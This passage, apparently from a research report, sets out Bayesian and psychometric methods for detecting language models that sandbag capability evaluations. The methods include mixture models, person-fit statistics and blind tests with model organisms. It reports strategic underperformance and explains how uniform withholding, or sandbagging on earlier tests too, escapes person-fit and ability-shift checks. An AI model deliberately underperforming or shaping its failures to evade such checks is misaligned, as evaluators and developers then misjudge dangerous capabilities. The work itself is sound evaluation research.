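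Here θᵢ is the student's ability, bⱼ is the item's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns their difference into a probability. If the student spent long enough on the item, s_ij is 1 and the chance of success depends on ability; otherwise s_ij is 0 and the student succeeds at the guessing rate g. In one study with real data and one with simulated data, the effort-moderated model fitted better than a standard model, and its ability estimates agreed better with other measures.

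Wise and Kingsbury (2015), in *Modeling Student Test-Taking Motivation in the Context of an Adaptive Achievement Test*, applied it to the mathematics results of 285,230 American students. They counted an answer as a rapid guess if it took less than a tenth of the item's average time or less than ten seconds, whichever was shorter. About 1 per cent of answers were rapid guesses. These were correct 21 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance with five options, compared with 52 per cent for the other answers.

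The students switched back and forth between rapid guessing and making an effort. After a student's first rapid guess, 81 per cent of the remaining answers still showed effort, and after the sixth, 67 per cent did. One student made an almost unbroken string of 25 rapid guesses, four of them correct, then answered 18 items with effort and got nearly all of them right. This switching is evidence against models in which a student gives up at some point and never tries again.

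Averages made students' switching between effort and rapid guessing look like a gradual loss of effort. Among the 5,567 least motivated students, the share of rapid guesses rose smoothly from under 5 per cent at the start of the test to about 35 per cent near the end, but the answers that did show effort were no less accurate later in the test. Similarly, a language model could have a steady success rate of 66 per cent because it answers most items as well as it can and fails the others completely.

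The effort-moderated model in effect leaves out rapid guesses when scoring, so a student who guessed on ten of 50 items gets an estimate based on 40, with a larger margin of error. It also relies on response time to determine s_ij. Evaluators of language models have no equivalent measure, because a language model can write just as much before a deliberately wrong answer as before an honest one. Leaving out items is also riskier when the withholding is strategic, since the withheld items may be the ones that test the dangerous capabilities the evaluation was meant to measure.

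### When the affected items are known

Sometimes the evaluator can guess which items a model would withhold. Research on test "speededness" gives a precedent. Students who run out of time do badly on the last items, and psychometricians have described this with two hidden classes, one that ran out of time and one that didn't. The class belongs to the person, but it affects only some of the items:

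logit P(x_ij = 1) = θᵢ − bⱼ − zᵢ × δⱼ

The drop δⱼ is zero for most items and positive for those at the end of the test. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) fitted a model of this kind to responses from 3,000 people to 26 items. The model placed 25.8 per cent in the second class. Six of the items came at the end of this version of the test and earlier in another, so researchers could measure how much harder the same items became when people were short of time.

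For language models, the affected items might be those on virology or cyberattacks. Suppose four of the 20 items in the earlier example are on one of these subjects, and a run gets 13 of the other 16 right and none of these four. If sandbagging affects only those four, the likelihood ratio in favor of sandbagging is (0.90 / 0.20)⁴, or about 410, and with π at 0.10 the probability that the run is sandbagging is 0.98. Under the original two-class model, the same total score of 13 made it almost certain that the run was honest.

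The result depends on the four items being no harder for an honest model than the other 16. The evaluator also needs some items for which δⱼ is zero, known as anchors. If every item has the same drop, the evaluator can't use the equation to tell a sandbagging run from one with a lower θᵢ.

### Mixed membership

In the nested model described earlier, each model has its own tendency to sandbag a run. Mixed membership applies this idea to the items within a run. Each run has its own share gᵢ of withheld items:

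gᵢ ~ Beta(a, b)

z_ij ~ Bernoulli(gᵢ)

x_ij ~ Bernoulli(p) if z_ij = 0, or Bernoulli(q) if z_ij = 1

A run is honest when gᵢ = 0 and sandbagged throughout when gᵢ = 1. Most partial sandbagging falls between these values. A run's success rate is p − gᵢ × (p − q), so if the evaluator keeps only the total scores, mixed membership looks the same as a single class whose success rates vary between q and p.

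Brown and Böckenholt developed a model like this for job applicants because they thought few people fake every answer. An applicant with nothing to hide on a question has no reason to lie about it, and many people want to keep seeing themselves as honest. The model can separate honest answers from faked ones because they have different structures. In their application, honest answers depend on five personality traits, while faked answers depend on a single tendency to look like the ideal employee. They tested the method on simulated data and on recruitment records, where other information about the applicants supported its results.

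An evaluator would need a similar contrast for language models. Honest answers should be wrong more often on harder items, so withheld answers would stand out if they were wrong regardless of difficulty. But that contrast may be weak. In Cacioli's experiments, two Llama models that followed an instruction to underperform still did better on questions that were normally easier for them.

Seitz and Ulitzsch (2026), in *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments*, added response times without using a fixed cut-off. Their model allows three strategies for each answer: honest, an honest answer edited to look better, and pure faking. The likelihood is

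L = Πᵢ Πⱼ Σ_c P(z_ij = c) × P(x_ij | c) × f(t_ij | c)

where c is the strategy, t_ij is the time person i took on item j, and f is the distribution of times under that strategy. The sum is inside both products, so each answer can have its own class. The probability of each strategy depends on the person's inclination to fake and on how much the item invites it. A separate number for each person sets how far faking changes their answers, so this model includes both classes and degrees.

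Seitz and Ulitzsch recovered the parameters well from simulated data and applied the model to 1,824 people in a job application setting. They let pure faking be faster or slower than honest answering, because earlier studies disagree about which is faster. An evaluator who used the length of a language model's reasoning in place of response time should likewise not assume that sandbagging makes the reasoning longer or that it makes it shorter.

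### A continuous effort parameter

Sandbagging can also be a matter of degree from the start. Let effort, e, be the share of its capability that a model shows, so that full effort is 1. If withheld items always fail, the score follows

k ~ Binomial(n, e × p)

Honest runs are then a special case, and the prior should give that case its own probability:

e = 1 with probability 1 − π

e ~ Beta(a, b) with probability π

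Without the lump of probability at full effort, the statistical model would imply that every run holds back at least slightly. If withheld items succeed at a rate q, the success rate becomes e × p + (1 − e) × q. Restricting e to 0 or 1 gives back the two-class model.

The table compares three descriptions of a sandbagging run on the 20-item test, each against an honest run with a success rate of 0.80. In the last column, all levels of effort below 1 are equally probable.

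| Score out of 20 | LR, q = 0.10 | LR, partial class at 0.66 | LR, continuous effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | about 1 in 700 billion | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| 13 | 7 in 100 million | 3.4 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 29 | 29 |
| 6 | 5,300 | 530 | 36,000 |

With continuous effort, a score of 13 barely changes the probability of sandbagging, and a score of 10 is fairly strong evidence of sandbagging instead of strong evidence of honesty. The columns differ only in the assumption about how sandbagging models behave. The figures are also calculated as if the honest rate were known to be 0.80.

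When the honest rate is unknown, effort and capability are hard to separate. If effort is the same in every run, the scores determine only the product of effort and capability, e × p. For example, a 45 per cent success rate could come from a model with an effort of 0.9 and a capability of 0.5, one with an effort of 0.6 and a capability of 0.75, or a fully honest model with a capability of 0.45.

Placing a lump of prior probability on full effort doesn't remove this ambiguity. Suppose the evaluator gives full effort a prior probability of 0.50, and considers all capabilities, and all lower levels of effort, equally probable. After an unlimited number of items with a success rate of exactly 45 per cent, the probability of full effort is still only 0.56. It would be 0.82 with a success rate of 80 per cent, and 0.30 with 10 per cent, because under these priors a low product of capability and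 effort is more likely to involve low effort.

Item difficulty can help distinguish partial sandbagging from lower capability. Suppose half the items are easy and half are hard, and a model trying its best would get 95 per cent of the easy ones and 55 per cent of the hard ones right, or 75 per cent overall. If it withholds 40 per cent of its answers at random, its success rates fall to 57 and 33 per cent, which average 45 per cent. According to the simplest item response model, an honest model with the same average would get about 74 per cent of the easy items and 16 per cent of the hard ones right. A hundred items would usually be enough to tell these two patterns apart.

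But a model that chooses what to withhold can avoid the difference. If it lowers its success rate from 95 to 74 per cent on the easy items and from 55 to 16 per cent on the hard ones, it matches the weaker model exactly. Both changes divide the odds of success by about 6.6, so they are the same drop on the logit scale.

### A category or a matter of degree

Researchers who study feigning in people disagree about whether it is a category or a matter of degree. They have tried to settle this with taxometric methods, which test for a boundary in the data. One method ranks people by their score on one test and cuts the list at successive points. At each cut, it calculates how much better the people above the cut did on a second test than the people below it. If there are two distinct groups, the difference peaks where the cut separates them, whereas a continuum produces no such peak in the middle.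 Newer versions compare the resulting curve with those from simulated categories and continua, and summarise the comparison in an index from 0 to 1. Values above 0.55 favour categories, and values below 0.45 favour a continuum.

There is evidence that effort falls into distinct categories. In a study of 300 people who took the Victoria Symptom Validity Test, a test of effort, during routine neuropsychological care, accuracy scores suggested separate groups with adequate and inadequate effort. About 13 or 14 per cent were in the inadequate group. They also did worse on memory tests and on part of an IQ test, which is consistent with holding back throughout the assessment but could also reflect real impairment.

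The evidence for a continuum comes from more people and more tests. Among 527 adults seeking compensation, scores on the Victoria test, the TOMM and a third memory test fit a continuum under all three taxometric procedures the researchers tried. When they added measures of exaggerated psychiatric symptoms for 506 of the adults, the index was between 0.20 and 0.40. *Are Exaggerated Health Complaints Continuous or Categorical* (2009) likewise found that exaggerated health complaints fit a continuum better than separate groups of malingerers and non-malingerers.

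The continuum has somewhat better support, especially since early taxometric studies of personality often used methods biased towards finding types. However, everyone in the larger study was seeking compensation, so many may have had a reason to exaggerate a little, whereas a sample from ordinary care may contain mostly honest people and a few obvious cases.

Both sides could be partly right if people first decide whether to feign and then how much. The feigners in the experiments by Ortega and colleagues all received the same kind of instruction, yet their scores ranged from 6 to 37 out of 45. A point mass at full effort with a continuous distribution below it represents both decisions, so it is a better default for language models than either extreme. Experiments with password-locked models can't settle the question for AI because the researchers decide which models sandbag and train them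 accordingly.

### Person-fit

Item response theory offers a way to look for partial sandbagging without saying in advance which items are affected. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used its two-parameter version:

P(x_ij = 1) = σ(aⱼ × (θᵢ − bⱼ))

The discrimination aⱼ sets how sharply success on item j depends on ability. Evaluators estimate aⱼ and the item's difficulty bⱼ from many models' answers, then estimate the audited model's ability θᵢ and check how well its answers fit that estimate.

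Suppose a model with an estimated ability θᵢ has success probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 on four items. It has about a 40 per cent chance of passing the two easy items and failing the two hard ones (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8), but only a 0.12 per cent chance of the reverse (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2). Both patterns have two correct answers, so a statistical model based on total scores treats them alike. The study computes a statistic, l_z, by taking the logarithm of the pattern's probability, subtracting the value expected at that ability, and dividing by the standard deviation. A strongly negative l_z means that the pattern is unusually improbable for a model of that ability.

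Psychologists had already used this idea to detect deliberate faking. Zickar and Drasgow, in *Detecting Faking on a Personality Instrument Using Appropriateness Measurement*, compared people told to answer honestly with people told to make a good impression. At low false-positive rates, person-fit statistics detected more fakers than a scale designed to identify self-flattering answers.

In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues published a test of person-fit on 196 HarmBench items. The models exaggerated their caution about harmful requests rather than hiding a capability. A system prompt told them that they were being evaluated and had them exaggerate on every item, only in the harm category where the model was weakest, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The auditor flagged a run if its person-fit statistic, l_z, was −0.87 or lower, a threshold that set the false-alarm rate at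 10 per cent.

| Where the caution applied | Runs flagged by person-fit | Rate | Typical shift in estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harm category | 28 of 31 | 90% | 0.24 to 0.35 logits |
| Only with a trigger phrase | 29 of 30 | 97% | 0.24 to 0.35 logits |
| Every item | 11 of 31 | 35% | 1.69 logits |

Person-fit statistics miss uniform changes because they compare a model's answers with the ability estimated from those same answers. If a model raises or lowers its performance on every item by the same amount δ on the ability scale, each probability becomes σ(aⱼ × (θᵢ − δ − bⱼ)). The auditor then estimates an ability of θᵢ − δ, and the answers match those expected from an ordinary model of that ability. The sandbagging model in the earlier example, which got 74 per cent of the easy items and 16 per cent of the hard ones right, would pass this check for the same reason.

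The 35 per cent is an average over three kinds of prompt. Person-fit flagged only four of 21 uniform runs when the prompt gave a plain instruction or a persona, but seven of ten when it gave an incentive. The incentive may have made models more cautious on some items than on others, so that the change was no longer uniform.

To remedy this, the auditor re-estimated the model's ability from 40 items and flagged the run if the result differed from the model's earlier estimate by more than the measurement error expected of such a short test. This check caught 84 per cent of the uniform runs, including all those with plain or persona prompts that person-fit had missed. Together, the two checks detected between 94 and 97 per cent of runs in each of the three groups. A run counts as detected if either check flags it, so the combined false-alarm rate is at least the 10 per cent for person-fit alone.

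A change in ability can have causes other than sandbagging. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use the same check to detect whether a company has replaced the model behind its interface, and an ordinary update could also trigger it. A new model has no earlier results to compare with, and a model that also sandbagged its earlier tests would show no shift.

In a mixture model, person-fit can serve as one more flag, but how useful it is depends on the kind of sandbagging. With π at 0.10, a flag raises the probability of the sandbagging class to 0.50 if sandbagging affects one category and to 0.28 if it affects every item. If it affects every item, the absence of a flag lowers the probability only from 0.10 to 0.07.

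These rates come from about 30 runs of each kind, so the true rate behind the 90 per cent figure could plausibly be anywhere from 74 to 98 per cent. The models were following a prompt, and the researchers note that a scheming model could vary its answers more cleverly. Hiding a capability might leave a different pattern from exaggerated caution, since the model would fail items it finds easy instead of passing items it finds hard. Person-fit would also need a comparison group that answered those items honestly.

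## From class probabilities to a capability estimate

The probability that a model sandbagged is an intermediate result. A developer deciding on safeguards needs an estimate of what the model can do, and that estimate has to allow for both honest effort and sandbagging as explanations of the scores.

Suppose a model succeeds on half the items in every run. The evaluator gives a probability of 0.7 that it was honest throughout and 0.3 that it sandbagged throughout. If it was honest, its capability is 0.50. If it sandbagged, and sandbagging divides the odds of success by 4, its capability is 0.80. The mean is

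0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.59

which describes neither case. A 95 per cent interval runs from 0.50 to 0.80, and nearly all of it consists of values that neither explanation supports. It is clearer to report both capabilities with their probabilities.

This kind of two-peaked posterior for capability arises when all of a model's runs share one class. If the model sandbagged in only some of them, the posterior usually has a single peak.

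### Decisions at a threshold

Suppose a developer requires safeguards for any model with a capability above 0.75. The mean of 0.59 is well below that, but there is a 0.3 probability that the model is above it. For any threshold T, the evaluator adds up the two cases:

P(capability > T) = P(honest) × P(capability > T if honest) + P(sandbagging) × P(capability > T if sandbagging)

In *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) object to comparing a single figure with a threshold. If the threshold is 25 per cent, they argue, it makes little sense to treat 24.9 as harmless and 25.1 as risky. They call for decision criteria based on probabilities instead.

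One such criterion compares the costs of the two possible mistakes. If P is the probability that the model is above the threshold, safeguards are the cheaper choice when

P × (cost of missing a dangerous model) > (1 − P) × (cost of needless safeguards)

Suppose a miss causes a loss of ten units and needless safeguards cause a loss of one. The expected loss is then 0.3 × 10 = 3 units without safeguards and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 units with them. A developer who looked only at the mean would choose the option with the higher expected loss. A further test that settled the question would be worth up to 0.7 units.

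The example treats the capability of a sandbagging model as known, but an evaluator usually knows only a range. The table keeps the capability of an honest model at 0.50 and varies that of a sandbagging model. The last column shows how many times worse a miss must be than needless safeguards before safeguards become the better choice.

| Capability if the model sandbagged | Mean capability | Probability above 0.75 | Break-even cost ratio |
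|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 2.3 |
| Around 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| Anywhere from 0.50 to 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 5.7 |

The mean hardly changes, but the probability of exceeding the threshold halves. If a miss is ten times as bad, safeguards have the lower expected loss in all three rows. If it is three times as bad, they have the lower expected loss only in the first row. The class probability also depends on the prior π, so the evaluator should check whether the decision holds over a range of values for π.

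### Deleting suspicious runs or taking the best one

Deleting the runs that are probably sandbagged and averaging the rest is simpler, but it discards the uncertainty about whether the runs were sandbagged. In the example above, the probability of sandbagging is below one half, so the evaluator would delete nothing and report 0.50, omitting the 0.3 probability of a much higher capability. If the probability of sandbagging were 0.6, the evaluator would delete every run and have no estimate.

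Deleting suspect runs can work when each run has its own class. In the 20-item example with fixed rates of 0.70 and 0.40, deleting every run with 9 or fewer correct answers leaves the correct average of 70 per cent. This is partly luck, because the loss of some low-scoring honest runs offsets the few sandbagging runs that remain. If every run is honest and success rates follow the Beta(7, 3) distribution, the same rule deletes 11 per cent of the runs and raises the average from 70 to 74 per cent. A mixture model keeps all the runs and, when it estimates p, weights each one by its probability of being honest.

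Taking the best run is worse, because it can overstate an honest model's capability and understate a sandbagging model's. If an honest model has a capability of 70 per cent, its best score in ten 20-item runs will average 85 per cent, and its best in a hundred will average 93 per cent. If an equally capable model sandbags in every run, with a success rate of 40 per cent, its best score in ten will average only 57 per cent. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) criticises a related measure, the probability of at least one success in k attempts, as convenient but fragile on small benchmarks. When luck could not have produced a success, as with a working exploit for a software vulnerability, one success is still enough to establish that the model can do that task, but not how often.

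### Pooling evaluations and evaluators

A hierarchical model can combine results from several evaluations and several testing organisations. For language model m, evaluation e and evaluator l, the honest and sandbagging success rates could be

logit(p) = θ_m − d_e + v_l + u_me

logit(q) = logit(p) − δ

Here θ_m is the model's general capability, d_e is the difficulty of the evaluation, and v_l is an adjustment for the evaluator's tools and prompts. The last term, u_me, lets a model be honestly better or worse at one evaluation than its general capability predicts. Each run has a class indicator z, as before.

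The evaluator adjustment, v_l, helps with technical faults. If one organisation's tools often crash, all the models it tests will score lower, and v_l will account for much of the drop unless the other organisations use the same tools.

A low score on a single evaluation is harder to interpret, because either sandbagging or an honest weakness (u_me) could explain it. Suppose a model's other results predict 70 per cent on a test of dangerous capabilities, but it scores 40 per cent over many runs. Let δ be 1.25, which would account for the whole gap, and π be 0.10. The probability of sandbagging is then 0.72 if honest strengths and weaknesses have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logit scale, but only 0.20 if the standard deviation is 1. The evaluator therefore needs results from many honest models to learn how uneven honest capabilities usually are.

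HiBayES pools results in this way but has no sandbagging class. Luettgau and colleagues used it to analyse Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and estimated success rates of 47 per cent for coding and 84 per cent for reasoning. A simple average over all the questions would be about 78 per cent, because most of them tested reasoning. The model's estimate of overall performance was midway between the two domain rates, with an interval wide enough to include both.

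Luettgau and colleagues mention sandbagging once, as an example of a test condition whose effect an evaluator could estimate. Estimating that effect requires knowing which runs were sandbagged, for instance because the prompt told the model to underperform. None of their statistical models includes a hidden class for sandbagged runs. If a model sandbagged on one of five evaluations, scoring 40 per cent on that one and 70 per cent on the others, such a framework would treat the low score as genuine and lower its estimate of overall capability to around 64 per cent.

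They treat two models as performing equally well if one model's 95 per cent interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule would also be misleading for a mixture. The suspected model in the first example has an interval from 0.50 to 0.80, so it would count as equivalent to an honest model measured at 0.65, even though its capability is not 0.65 under either explanation.

Searches found no successor to HiBayES that adds a sandbagging class. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, whose models are part of the HiBayES software, compares four ways of calculating uncertainty, but none is a latent-class model. It found that hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework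 for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) combines pass rates across scenarios, instances and samples, and warns that averages can hide poor performance in particular domains.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *HSPR*, predict an agent's score on a full software benchmark from 5 to 20 per cent of its tasks, so any sandbagging on those tasks would carry over to the prediction. A funding proposal on Manifund, *bayesian modelling of llm capabilities from evals*, lists finding signs of sandbagging as one possible use of a Bayesian model of capabilities.

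Adding a hidden class to such a framework is simple in principle, but there are far fewer language models than test items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used half of their models to pick the 25 HarmBench items that seemed to separate models best. In the other half, those items kept only 38 per cent of their estimated discrimination, or 76 per cent when they added suitable priors. An evaluator with only a few models should therefore start with few parameters and informative priors.

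### Recovering known values

The evaluator should test the mixture model on simulated data before fitting it to real scores. One way to do this is simulation-based calibration, which *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) introduced. The evaluator draws values of p, q and π from the priors, simulates runs with those values, fits the model to the runs and checks where the true values fall in the posterior. Over many repetitions, the 90 per cent intervals should contain the true values about 90 per cent of the time. The posteriors taken together should also resemble the prior, as *Applying Bayesian Analysis Guidelines to Empirical Software Engineering Data* (2021) explains.

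*Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out that a faulty program can pass this check if its posterior never moves away from the prior. The evaluator should therefore also simulate data at a few fixed values, with the same number of runs and items as the real study. With 20 runs and π at 0.10, about one simulated dataset in eight will contain no sandbagging at all, so π cannot be estimated precisely. Simulating only honest runs, with varying success rates, will show how often the mixture model falsely detects sandbagging.

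### Checking the fit to real scores

In a posterior predictive check, the evaluator uses the fitted model to generate new sets of scores and compares them with the real ones. Luettgau and colleagues mention these checks but do not cover them. The share of very low scores and the variation between runs are more informative to compare than the average score, which almost any fitted model will reproduce.

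Repeated answers to the same item can also reveal a misfit that single answers do not. Suppose the statistical model predicts a 50 per cent success rate on an item and the true rate is 80 per cent. With one answer, the squared standardised error is always 1, the value expected from a perfect fit. With ten answers, it averages 4.2. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a real case in which a model fitted to 183 instruction-following items had an average squared standardised error of 1.01 on single answers, but repeated answers revealed a misfit.

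A wrong model can also pass a predictive check by overfitting, as *Bayesian Workflow* notes. To guard against this, the evaluator can fit the model without some of the runs and test how well it predicts them.

### Why a second class may fit better

The two-class model should then be compared with the continuous-effort model and with a single honest class whose success rates vary. Beating a single binomial is not enough, because ordinary evaluation data often do not follow one. *HoF-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on finding software vulnerabilities, compared binomial and beta-binomial models of repeated attempts in a setting that did not involve sandbagging. The beta-binomial improved the predictive score, a sum of log probabilities for left-out data, by 155, with a standard error of 21.

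Luettgau and colleagues found a pattern even more suggestive of two classes in GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents. Across 11,650 attempts at 165 tasks, the success rates had two peaks, because models either passed or failed most tasks on every attempt. The researchers attribute the peaks to tasks that were too easy or too hard. A beta-binomial model again fitted the data better than a binomial. An analyst who took the lower peak for sandbagging would mistake task difficulty for deliberate failure.

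The same mistake can occur with runs. Suppose every run is honest, with success rates that follow Beta(7, 3), and each run has three items. A two-class binomial with π = 0.38, p = 0.81 and q = 0.52 predicts the same distribution of scores. Fitting it would give an estimate of 38 per cent for the share of sandbagged runs and 81 per cent for capability, even though no run was sandbagged and the average success rate was 70 per cent. With more items per run, the two models' predictions no longer match exactly, but a two-class binomial will still fit these scores better than a single binomial does.

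More data does not reliably reveal how many classes there are. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) proves this for models that estimate the number of classes. If the assumed distribution within each class is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of any particular number of classes goes to zero as the data grow, because the model keeps adding classes to make up for the poor fit. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) gives a similar warning. Real scores are never exactly binomial or beta-binomial, so strong statistical support for a second class may show only that the distribution assumed for the first has the wrong shape.

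Better evidence comes from patterns that only sandbagging would explain. For instance, if the low-scoring runs are sandbagged, they should become more common when a high score has bad consequences for the evaluated model, and less common after training on correct demonstrations. If the two-class and continuous-effort models predict about equally well, the evaluator should report the capability estimate from each.

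### Blind tests

The last check uses model organisms mixed with honest controls. The analysts should fix their method in advance and not know which models are sandbagging, or how many. The auditing game by Taylor and colleagues is a precedent, but they say that ten organisms and one detection team are too few to estimate detection rates. Even if the analysts flag none of 60 honest models, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. About 60 sandbagging models would be enough to measure a detection rate of 80 per cent to within ten percentage points.

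*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) uses a set of nearly that size, with 48 model organisms built from three base models. Three organisms, one per base model, are prompted to answer badly. The other 45 come from three training methods, each repeated five times per base model. One of these methods trains a model to answer wrongly whenever it sees a sign of evaluation. But the repetitions are closely related, and the set has only 12 distinct combinations of base model and method, counting prompting as a method.

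The honest controls should include weaker models that score about as low as the sandbagging ones, since these are the hardest cases for a mixture model. Some should also have harmless oddities, because in the auditing game, benign models trained to use double negatives caused false alarms in the probes.

The organisers should score the stated probabilities as well as the verdicts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for sandbagging, 0 for honest). Lower is better, and answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25. The probabilities stated in the auditing game scored 0.63 in the first phase and 0.45 in the second, although the rules encouraged extreme answers. The organisers should also check the capability estimates against the scores the organisms reach when their sandbagging is switched off.

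### What to publish

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, propose an Evaluation Card on which researchers document and justify their modelling decisions. For a mixture analysis, the analyst should publish:

- the item-level results of every run, with the prompts, tools and evaluator, and the reason for each exclusion
- the full statistical model, its priors and code, and the evidence behind the assumed effect of sandbagging
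- the capability estimate under each class, the class probabilities, and the probability of exceeding each relevant threshold
- the range of priors and cost ratios over which the decision stays the same
- the fit and capability estimates of the single-class and continuous-effort models
- the results of the simulations and blind tests, including the number of honest controls and false alarms
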